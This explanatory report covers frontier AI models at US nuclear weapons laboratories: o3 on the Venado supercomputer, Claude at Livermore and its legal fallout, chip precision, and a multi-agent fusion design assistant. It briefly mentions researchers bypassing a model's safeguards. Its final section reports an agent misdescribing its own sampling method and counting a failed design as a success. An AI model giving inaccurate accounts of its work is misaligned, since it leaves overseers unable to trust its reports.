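# Frontier AI models on national laboratory supercomputers: simulation, cyber defence and safeguards

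## What the weapons laboratories compute, and what it means to install a model there

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories design and assess US nuclear weapons. Since 2025 they have run commercial frontier models on classified supercomputers, alongside the physics codes and data they use to maintain the nuclear stockpile. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually built by private companies such as OpenAI. Officials expect them to help simulate weapons, defend computer networks and detect other countries' attempts to build nuclear weapons. Most public information about how well this works comes from announcements, and less comes from published measurements.

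The laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the stockpile, though contractors run them day to day.

### Simulation in place of testing

The United States conducted 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Laboratories relied on these tests to find out whether a design worked. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) calls them "final exams" for the warheads and for the scientists who built them. The last test, Divider, took place in September 1992 (Sandia Lab News, 2024).

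In the same year President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium on explosive nuclear tests. President Bill Clinton extended it in 1993 and asked the Department of Energy for another way to maintain confidence in the weapons. Victor Reis, then an assistant secretary there, chaired the small team that devised what became stockpile stewardship, which uses simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to keep the weapons safe and reliable.

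The moratorium is voluntary. Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. In October and November 2025, President Donald Trump suggested that the country might resume testing, and that December the Congressional Research Service could not tell what change of policy, if any, would follow. An underground explosion in Nevada that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

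Ending underground nuclear tests made computers far more important to the weapons laboratories. In 1993, planners thought they had about ten years to make the fastest machines 10,000 times faster, because the weapons were ageing and the last people with testing experience were about to retire. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every 18 months, would have delivered a factor of about 100 in that time. To close the gap, the department founded what is now the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme in 1995, and the laboratories pushed the computer industry towards machines in which thousands of processors share one problem, which is what people now mean by high-performance computing. The original goal was 100 trillion calculations per second. El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer at the centre of the programme today, peaks at 1.8 quintillion, 18,000 times as many.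 The peak figure comes from *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026), in which the NNSA administrator asked Congress for $910 million for the programme for the 2027 fiscal year.

The codes on these machines combine several kinds of physics, including the flow of metal during an implosion, the behaviour of matter so hot that radiation drives its motion, and the ageing of plutonium. NNSA's *About ASC* describes the purpose as a move from "test-based confidence to simulation-based confidence". Each year the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command send the President and Congress an assessment of whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and the directors rely heavily on simulation to make that judgement.

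The laboratories combine simulation with physical evidence. When stewardship began, many experts expected helium bubbles in old plutonium to merge into larger voids and weaken the metal. Scientists modelled the damage atom by atom, examined old metal from the stockpile and made samples that aged artificially fast, and they found no such voids. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last 85 years or more. In their insider's account, Reis and colleagues add that, as of 2016, nobody had complete data on aged plutonium under the conditions of a real implosion. The best-known doubters, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, told the Senate in 1999 that nobody had made the scientific case for doing without nuclear tests over the long term.

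According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), Los Alamos (12,800 permanent employees) and Livermore (8,600) have historically designed the nuclear part of every American warhead. Sandia (14,200) is responsible for the non-nuclear components that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and for fitting it to a missile or aircraft.

Their mission is also widening beyond upkeep. Williams told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. Williams expects the supercomputers and AI to speed up the design of new weapons, so a model installed alongside the physics codes may help with new warheads as well as old ones.

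### Weights, and what a laboratory can do with them

A language model is stored as a very large file of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without going through the company that made it.

Running a model means giving it text and reading what comes back. This doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone saves the text and feeds it in again. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as a laboratory's own reports, and does change the weights. Training from scratch starts from random numbers and takes an enormous amount of text and computing time. Companies do this for frontier models, although laboratories train smaller scientific models of their own.

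The distinction matters a lot for Restricted Data, the US legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. If staff only run a model on secret documents, its weights don't change, and the secrets are stored in the logs and saved text. If staff fine-tune the model on those documents, the new weights may be able to reproduce parts of them, so the laboratory has to guard the weights as closely as the documents.

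A surrogate model is a fast statistical model trained to imitate a slow physics simulation. Engineers run the full simulation many times with different inputs and train the surrogate to predict the output. The surrogate produces a result almost at once, but it is dependable only for cases that resemble its training data. An agent is an AI model that takes actions in steps, such as writing an input file, running a code and reading the result. An agent might use a surrogate to screen thousands of options quickly and then run the full simulation on the few that look best.

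### Where the data goes

The easiest way to use a commercial model is through a chat service in a commercial cloud, for unclassified work only. Sandia opened one to its staff in May 2024, the first site in the weapons complex to do so. SandiaAI Chat sends questions to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the laboratory has its own copy of ChatGPT. Mike Vigil, a project manager quoted in Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, says that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or answers, that only Sandia can see them, and that the system does not learn from earlier questions. Staff can therefore enter some kinds of sensitive unclassified information. Automatic filters still screen the requests, and Sandia's IT staff check whatever is flagged, which had all been false alarms by the time of the announcement. Sandia's security testers did find a few ways around the filters and reported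 them to Microsoft. Because the computers belong to Microsoft, the privacy depends on configuration and contract. Microsoft also limits how many questions Sandia can send at a time.

A classified cloud works much the same way, except that the provider's machines sit on a network closed to the public internet. Classified questions leave the laboratory's building but stay on government-approved classified systems. The provider's administrators, who hold security clearances, maintain the machines and may be technically able to see what passes through them. What the model's developer can see depends on the contract.

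Installing the weights on the laboratory's own classified machine goes furthest, and Los Alamos did this with OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. The developer hands over the file, and staff carry it across the air gap, the lack of any network connection between a secure system and the outside. The questions, answers and simulation results then stay inside, where only cleared laboratory users and administrators can access them. This protects the secrets, but the developer cannot watch for misuse or fix a fault remotely, and it must trust the laboratory with its most valuable file.

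### The case for putting the model beside the codes

Co-location means running an AI model on the same secure computers that hold the simulation codes and sensitive data. The simplest argument for it is secrecy. The codes and their results can't go to a company's servers, so the model has to be installed where they are.

A more ambitious argument concerns a loop. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a loop in which AI guides the design of an experiment, the supercomputer carries it out, and the resulting data goes back into training the model. In practice, the model proposes a simulation, perhaps with a different material or a higher temperature. An agent writes the input file and starts the code, and the supercomputer runs it and returns a result. The model can then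 read the result and propose the next run in the same session, with its weights unchanged. Alternatively, the laboratory can save the result along with thousands of others and fine-tune the model on them, so that the next round starts from a better model. If a person has to carry files from one network to another at any of these steps, the loop can go no faster than that person.

CSIS adds a commercial reason, which is that AI companies are running short of high-quality training data and the laboratories' machines can generate physics data that exists nowhere else. Congress supported the idea in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry and refers to "self-improving AI models".

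CSIS goes too far, though, in treating simulation results as a kind of new measurement. A simulation returns the consequences of the physics programmed into it, and a model trained on the results will reproduce any mistakes in that physics. The National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant fusion laser, shows how large such mistakes can be. When the department planned it, the best codes suggested that a small capsule of fuel would ignite at a scale the laboratory could reach, but by 2016 it still hadn't. Reis and colleagues explain that small flaws distorted the implosion far more than anyone had appreciated, and that even the 110-nanometre plastic membrane that held the capsule could substantially disturb it. Researchers needed much better instruments and full three-dimensional simulations to find this out. (The facility has since reached ignition, and in April 2025 a target that received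 2.08 megajoules yielded 8.6.) An AI model trained only on the earlier codes would have given the same wrong answer faster. How useful the loop is therefore depends heavily on how much experimental data goes into it.

### The Genesis Mission

The federal government now wants to build such loops across American science. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the Department of Energy to join federal scientific datasets, the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI models into one platform, train scientific models on it, and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The platform is to include "secure cloud-based AI computing environments" as well as the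 laboratories' machines, but the order does not specify which of these would take classified work.

In February 2026 the department published a first list of 26 problems for the mission. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security: responding to nuclear emergencies, digitising old test records, getting more out of experimental facilities, linking the design of weapons to their production, watching for proliferation, speeding up safety paperwork, and tracing nuclear material to its source. The count depends on how the problems are classified. Nuclear Engineering International counts only three that concern weapons development and deterrence, while the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* includes a problem that could be counted as an eighth,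 on materials for "strategic deterrence".

The item on old records is the most relevant to the weakness of the loop. The archive covers more than eight decades of classified experiments and weapons tests as well as unclassified research, and much of it exists only on paper or as photographs. The Department of Energy wants to use AI to turn it into searchable data that simulations can use, cross-referenced to the outcomes of historic tests, which the laboratories can't add to under the moratorium.

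None of the 26 items would have an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that nobody in the military or the government is proposing that. He worries instead that many people treat AI as an oracle.

### How far to trust the evidence

Official records (orders, testimony, press releases) are the most plentiful source on this subject. They are good evidence for dates, budgets and which machine holds what, but weak evidence for performance, because the institutions that write them also run the systems and ask Congress to fund them. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page of June 2025, is typical. It credits surrogate models with "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations but gives no figures, code or comparison. The numbers in the Genesis list, such as a cut of more than half in planning and documentation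 time, are targets.

Published experiments deserve more trust because outsiders can check the method. But they have to use open codes and unclassified problems, so readers have to judge how far the results apply to a weapons code. An engineering pilot can show that a set-up works across several sites without showing that it is useful. Case reports usually come from the team that did the work, and teams seldom write up failed attempts.

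Studies of detecting network intruders or hidden nuclear activity report error rates. These usually come from test data in which the target is much more common than in real life, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. In tests of safeguards, one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a test that finds none may only mean that the testers didn't try the right attack. Outside analysts mostly reason from public facts about systems they have never seen, so the strength of their arguments depends on their premises.

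The laboratories' own measurements on classified codes would be more conclusive than any of these, but outsiders can't see them. Livermore, Los Alamos and the department's headquarters did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment. The Genesis order requires a yearly report to the President on the platform's capabilities and measurable results, with the first due by 24 November 2026, but it does not require the department to publish the report.

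## Official records: which models were installed and which were withdrawn

OpenAI's o3 model has run on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos since 2025. The sequence of events is drawn from official releases and one journalist's visit. Livermore gave its staff Anthropic's Claude, but a presidential order in February 2026 made their continued access uncertain.

### Venado from January to August 2025

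Los Alamos inaugurated its Venado supercomputer in April 2024, according to *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Venado did unclassified science for its first year. Danny Perez's team, for example, used it to train surrogate models of the forces between atoms, which materials scientists need to predict how a fusion reactor wall will behave. The team ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and could finish a new surrogate within 24 hours, instead of the weeks it would have taken without Venado, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025).

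On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI to install the company's latest o-series models on Venado. These reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share the machine, which would move to a classified network.

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, gives more detail about the terms. The company had not yet chosen a model ("o1 or another o-series model"), and Microsoft would take part in the deployment. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. Neither party has publicly explained what the review involves or whether OpenAI could reject a use.

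Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights for o3 in locked metal briefcases. Its author, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory in January 2026.

On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 for researchers at all three laboratories, on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats. NNSA (2025) issued nearly the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of "o3", so Los Alamos and Vox are the sources for the specific model.

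Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer like Venado. That claim is fairly narrow, since National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* credits Anthropic with being the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks. A week before the Venado launch, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and NNSA had worked together for over a year on running Claude safely in top secret environments. The new step at Los Alamos was running a commercial frontier model on the laboratory's own supercomputer.

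### When the machine moved

Accounts differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. On 1 May 2025 Los Alamos wrote about the move in the present tense, and Mark Chadwick, who leads simulation and computation there, said it had "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". In the August release the laboratory said the move took place "earlier this year". Vox dates it to August and says staff used the system for a wide range of science until then.

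The laboratory's version is probably more accurate. A press office writing on 28 August would be unlikely to describe something from the same month as "earlier this year", and Keating may have confused the move with the launch announcement, which came in August. Each account may also be partly right, because moving a supercomputer between networks involves clearing off the old users and their data, reconnecting the machine and getting security approval, work that could easily have started in spring and finished in summer.

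If Venado was still on the unclassified network when the briefcases arrived, o3's weights may have spent up to three months there with less protection, and some of the early enthusiasm for the model came from people doing ordinary science. If Venado had already moved, only cleared staff ever used o3 there.

### What the hardware allows

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado with 2,560 Grace Hopper and 920 Grace CPU superchips from NVIDIA. A Grace Hopper joins a general-purpose processor (CPU) to a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. Running a language model consists almost entirely of such calculations. Each Grace CPU superchip has 144 processor cores and no GPU, so it suits scientific codes written only for CPUs.

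A model of o3's class is almost certainly too big for the memory of one GPU, so the software has to split each copy across several. It can run many copies at once, each serving multiple users. With 2,560 GPUs, Venado could hold enough copies for thousands of users and still have GPUs left for simulations. Los Alamos has not published how it divides the GPUs between the two uses, but a GPU that is running the model isn't available for simulations at that moment.

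Vox puts Venado's speed at around 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations per second, which would make it more than five times as fast as El Capitan, the Livermore machine that leads the world ranking. Yet Vox also ranks Venado 22nd in the world, and Los Alamos put it 19th in August 2025. The speed and the rankings must be based on different kinds of arithmetic. The rankings use the high-precision arithmetic that physics codes need, while 10 exaflops is only plausible for the much less precise arithmetic that AI models can use.

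### How staff use it, and how well it works

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that it was surprising "how fast people became dependent on it". This is the best public evidence that staff use the model a lot, but it is the impression of someone who runs the service. The laboratory has released no count of users, questions or projects. It says that the national laboratories use OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications", but it said much the same in January 2025, before o3 was on Venado, so the phrase is not evidence about classified work.

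Scientists type to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public types to ChatGPT. This is quite different from the loop that CSIS describes. Los Alamos may have built such a loop on Venado, but it has not announced one. Grider told Keating that the laboratory can give a weapon "the disease that we want" and then blow it up a thousand different ways. That description fits the physics codes, which the laboratories had long before they had language models.

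Vox also writes that the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests are "now training data" for AI. That goes further than anything Los Alamos has announced about o3. During the same visit, Grider showed Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. More likely, staff can give the model secret documents on a system approved for such material, without changing its weights.

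There is even less information on performance. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said at the launch that the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve experimental designs and run its facilities better. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that work which once took years "could happen in months". Neither gave an example with times measured before and after AI was used. Los Alamos did not let Keating ask the model questions, and no outsider has published a test of it on the laboratory's problems.

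Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia said that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission, as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. He leads a project to train a model on the laboratories' own data, so he has a reason to stress the shortcomings of commercial models. Still, his claim is plausible, because a company that has never held Restricted Data can't have trained a model on it.

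### Which model runs there now

When Los Alamos announced that it was running the "latest" reasoning model, o3 was no longer OpenAI's newest, because GPT-5 had come out three weeks earlier, on 7 August 2025. o3 is now several generations old. Los Alamos has not publicly named a newer model on Venado. Its page on the subject, *Super Intelligence* (the laboratory now mostly writes "SI" instead of "AI"), discusses Venado but names no model. This is only weak evidence that o3 is still in use, since a laboratory has little reason to advertise an upgrade on a classified machine.

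A cloud customer gets a new model when the company switches it on, but an upgrade on Venado would probably resemble the delivery of May 2025. OpenAI would have to hand over another full set of weights, and probably a new version of the software that runs them. Laboratory staff would carry both across the air gap, check and install them, and test whether the tools they had built around o3 still worked. If they had fine-tuned o3 on their own documents, they would have to repeat that on the new model, because the adjustments apply only to the old weights. The new model would also have to fit on Venado's existing chips.

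The company would also have to agree to each delivery. How often this has happened since 2025, if at all, is not public.

"The U.S. government can no longer set the pace", NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said at an Amazon event, as reported in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. For 30 years the agency had been the world's leading customer for supercomputers, and it could take five to seven years over a purchase. Williams compared AI to a river with industry in the fast water in the middle, and said that agencies use cloud services because those services keep pace with industry. By that reasoning, a model that has to be delivered in a briefcase will probably lag behind what industry is using.

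### What the move cost open science

Vox reports that Venado's transfer to the classified network cut off some unclassified research projects. Los Alamos says it had always planned the transfer, so the researchers presumably knew it was coming, though perhaps not so soon. The laboratory has few machines of this kind, so anyone who lost access would have needed equivalent GPUs elsewhere to keep working at the speed Perez's team had reached.

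The laboratory is responding by buying two more machines. In October 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that HPE and NVIDIA would build Mission, for assessing and modernising the stockpile without nuclear tests, and Vision, for running AI models and agents across national security, energy and science. Vox describes Vision as the machine for less classified work, so it is the closest replacement for what the scientists lost. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act also gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its national security work with AI.

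The timetable has slipped, or at least the early descriptions of it were too optimistic. In August 2025 Los Alamos planned to deploy an AI machine for basic science in 2026, and Vox expected both machines to debut that summer. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) said that a single server with the new processors would arrive over the summer for testing, and that it expected to fully deploy the two systems in 2027 and 2028. Neither is therefore in full service at the end of 2026. Open science at Los Alamos will have gone without a successor to Venado for at least a year and a half, and possibly about three years.

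### AI chips and double-precision arithmetic

Mission and Vision will both use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform. This raises a problem for the physics codes, because chip designers now put most of their effort into AI, which needs far less numerical precision than simulation does.

Computers store a double-precision number in 64 bits, which hold about 16 significant digits, and a single-precision number in 32 bits, which hold about seven. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 in single precision therefore gives 100,000,000. AI models often use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. This works because each answer depends on billions of approximate numbers, and a small error in any one of them rarely changes the next word.

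A physics simulation is more sensitive to rounding errors because it advances in small time steps, each starting from the result of the last, so the errors carry forward. A single-precision operation can be wrong by about six parts in 100 million. If a calculation took a million steps and every error fell in the same direction, the result would be off by about 6%. In double precision, the same worst case would be about one part in ten billion. Real errors partly cancel, so neither case is typical. But somebody who has to certify a warhead without testing it wants the rounding error to be negligible compared with the uncertainties in the physics.

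*As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* (Republic World, May 2026) describes the worries of Sandia's computing staff. Their machines simulate, among other things, how hypersonic weapons move through the atmosphere and what happens to a warhead when another detonates nearby. Steve Monk, who manages the high-performance computing team, said the laboratory felt pressure from both the direction of chip design and shortages. Ian Cutress, a chip analyst, said double-precision performance on NVIDIA's Rubin chips had declined "by some measures". Daniel Ernst of NVIDIA replied that the company remained committed to scientific computing and wanted a balanced chip that could run real applications alongside AI.

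Both can be right, because many physics codes spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. A chip with slower arithmetic but faster memory may still run them faster, and Los Alamos seems to be counting on this. Galen Shipman, its chief architect for advanced systems, says the joint work with NVIDIA concentrated on memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can fetch data) and improved performance on the laboratory's hardest workloads. NNSA published no figures with that claim, and the real test will come when the weapons codes run on Mission.

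Sandia is looking for alternatives in the meantime. It has tested chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup, which do double-precision arithmetic and can reconfigure themselves while a program runs. In May 2026 the chips passed a set of general supercomputing tests, and Sandia planned to decide that autumn whether to try them on problems closer to nuclear security work. James Laros, who runs the programme, said the laboratory must keep other options open because "the mission is not optional". AMD, which supplies El Capitan's processors, is also releasing a version of its chips for scientific computing.

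### A classified cloud for Restricted Data

On 30 June 2026, a month after Sandia's staff voiced these worries, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for data up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first cloud authorised to process such data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise. Earlier systems kept secret work largely within individual sites, and NNSA wants the laboratories that design weapons and the plants that make them to share the same tools.

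The executive order on the Genesis Mission left open whether classified work would run in the cloud or on the laboratories' own machines. NNSA has now partly answered that question, as its first Genesis workloads will run in the Amazon environment. In its announcement, NNSA listed product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis as uses, but did not name an AI model or give the number of users or the amount of computing power it had bought.

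By the end of 2026 the cloud had its authorisation and an intended purpose, but no published results. Upgrades should be easier than on Venado if Amazon can bring a new model into the classified network and have it approved. Approval could still take a long time, and Williams leaves out that step when comparing the system with commercial clouds.

### Claude at Livermore

In July 2025, Livermore extended Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's chat service for organisations, to its entire staff of about 10,000. Anthropic announced the expansion in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. It followed a pilot and a March event at which thousands of the laboratory's scientists learned about the tool.

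The work was unclassified. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reports that staff would later get a version for more sensitive unclassified data, once it had passed the review for FedRAMP High, the government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services. Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit. A chat service outside the classified network could help there with programming, published literature and paperwork, but staff could not give it weapons codes. The program was open to 10,000 people, but the number who used it may be very different.

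In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's limits on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's technology. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) named Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley among the places where staff had access to Claude, and reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, had ended its deal with the company. Livermore appears to have had a separate arrangement, so the end of that deal may not have affected it.

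The laboratories' deadline for complying is unclear. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that agencies already using the technology had six months to phase it out, but PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that only the Pentagon had six months and that most agencies had to stop at once. Some agencies acted without waiting for clarification, including the Department of Health and Human Services, which told its staff that it was switching Claude off.

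The Department of Energy was more cautious. On 6 March, an NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex, that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The department does not appear to have published the outcome, so there is no public confirmation that Livermore's staff lost access to Claude or regained it.

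NNSA has also not said whether its joint research with Anthropic continued after the order. Besides the work on top secret environments, NNSA had helped Anthropic build a safety classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic began running it on some of Claude's traffic in August 2025 and can presumably keep doing so without the government. Improving it without the government would be harder, because the company would need people who know which questions are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* offered the project as a blueprint for other AI developers.

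### Two courts, two statutes

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic products removed from its own systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the other.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin first issued a preliminary injunction. Staff at agencies such as Health and Human Services then regained access to Claude and their old conversations, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, the court set aside Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law in that case defines such a risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court held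 that a company enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith is not an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September the Washington court ruled the opposite way, by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the statute at issue, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority decided that Anthropic had done this when it trained Claude to decline certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with its government model after installation, but the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push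 updates to it.

Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, and the Pentagon's designation remains in force. The permanent injunction in California also stands, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Livermore belongs to the Department of Energy, so the designation doesn't directly govern its ordinary work, but it could still matter in projects the laboratory carries out for the Pentagon. I think the rulings left Livermore legally free to restore Claude after the injunction, though the department may not have wanted to.

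### Who can switch a model off

Anthropic's customers had another interruption on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which let the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users at once, and it restored Fable on 30 June, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Mythos returned only for government-approved US organisations. Any laboratory relying on either model through a cloud service would have lost access without notice.

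Weights on a laboratory's own machine would have kept working, an advantage of the Venado arrangement that matters more as staff grow dependent on the model. But Trump's February order covered all use of Anthropic's technology, so if Claude had been on Venado, Los Alamos would have had to stop using it too. The government triggered the loss of access in both 2026 episodes, so a plan that covers only a supplier going bankrupt or changing its mind would not have helped in either.

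The Washington ruling may also affect developers other than Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and those refusals remain in the weights when a model is installed on an air-gapped classified machine. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos also gave the company a say over uses through its review. If the government objected to those limits, it could use the court's broad reading of "manipulate" to argue for excluding OpenAI on similar grounds. OpenAI currently has much better relations with the Pentagon than Anthropic does, and it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network shortly after the break with Anthropic.

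The Department of Energy has started to reduce its reliance on any single AI supplier, at least for unclassified work. In July 2026 it showed a recorded demonstration of the Genesis platform, in which researchers choose among several models through one gateway with "no waiting on procurement", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. If one supplier drops out, researchers can pick another. Offering the same choice on Venado would require delivering each model separately and giving it a share of the chips.

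A laboratory could copy models with public weights across the air gap without negotiating with anyone, and no company could withdraw them. In May 2026 Reflection AI said that it would provide an open-source AI platform to all 17 Department of Energy laboratories. The agreement is so far a memorandum of understanding, and neither side answered Hansen's questions about it for *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*.

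## Experiments: language models that run physics codes

No test of o3 on Venado has been published, so the best evidence of what language models can do with a physics code comes from unclassified research. Most of that research is on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel until it burns. Staff of the weapons laboratories did much of the work, and they used o3 in two of the experiments.

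### What fusion shares with stockpile work

At the National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder and fill it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a fuel capsule inside the cylinder, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which sit in the capsule as a shell of ice around a ball of gas. If the gas at the centre gets hot and dense enough, it starts to burn and ignites the ice.

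Weapons codes simulate much of the same physics. Livermore uses its newest code of this kind, MARBL, for fusion and for other experiments relevant to its weapons mission. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme funds the laboratories' main project on AI agents for fusion design. According to R&D World, Livermore wants a reliable high-yield fusion design for national security applications.

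Writing input files, submitting hundreds of jobs and collecting the output are much the same in fusion and weapons work, so an agent that can do this for a fusion capsule could probably do it for a weapons code. Knowledge of the physics carries over less well, because language models learned about fusion from decades of open papers and have no such literature on weapons. Fusion researchers can also test a promising capsule by firing the laser at it, while warhead designers have had no full test since 1992.

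### How the Multi-Agent Design Assistant works

The Multi-Agent Design Assistant is a system of AI agents that designs fusion capsules. Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*. Most of them work at Livermore, one works at Los Alamos and one at Sandia.

The user starts with a request in plain language, for example to simulate ten variations within 5% of a standard capsule. In one demonstration the user also supplied a hand-drawn diagram of the capsule, and an open model that the team had fine-tuned on MARBL's documentation turned the request and diagram into a complete simulation.

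A planning agent breaks the request into tasks and hands them to the other agents. The simulation agent edits the input deck, a set of text files that specify the thickness of each capsule layer and how the simulation should run. The job management agent submits the runs to the supercomputer, monitors them for failures and restarts any that crash. MARBL takes about five minutes to simulate one implosion.

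The inverse design agent, which works back from the desired result to the dimensions, reads the output and decides what to try next. It can ask for more simulations or train a surrogate model, which the team calls Professor. For a design with five adjustable thicknesses, Professor needs about 3,000 simulations and about an hour of training on four processors. It then predicts a whole implosion, including the density at every radius and moment, in about two microseconds.

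The system uses these predictions to plot the fuel's temperature against its areal density, which measures how much material surrounds the hot centre. The Meldner curve on this plot marks the conditions beyond which the fuel burns by itself. The agent examines the plot, reasons about which thicknesses helped, and proposes the next set of designs.

Each agent has a limited set of tools and can't write and run arbitrary code, because the team found that this made the system more reliable.

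### From one burning design in 20 to all 20

Shachar and colleagues published a record of the agent improving a capsule over nine rounds of 20 designs, using the surrogate in place of MARBL. In the first round, one design crossed the Meldner curve. In the second, after the agent had concentrated on designs close to that one, 15 did. In the last round, the agent counted all 20 as successes, although it recorded one as slightly short of the curve.

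The researchers concede that an ordinary optimisation program would also have found a good design. They see the agent's advantage as flexibility, since a designer can state a goal in English, change it halfway and read the agent's reasons. The result is also limited to simulation. Professor models the capsule only by radius and time, so in effect it treats the capsule as perfectly round, and departures from roundness were a major cause of the delay in reaching ignition at the real facility.

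The record also shows the agent confidently describing a method it didn't follow. It wrote that it had chosen its first-round designs by Latin hypercube sampling, and it explained the method correctly. With 20 samples, the method divides the range of each thickness into 20 equal intervals, takes one value from each, and shuffles the values so that a large value of one thickness can go with a small value of another. But in the agent's first ten designs all five thicknesses rise together, so half of the sample explores a single diagonal line. Two of its 20 gas radii, 210 and 216 micrometres, also fall in the same interval.

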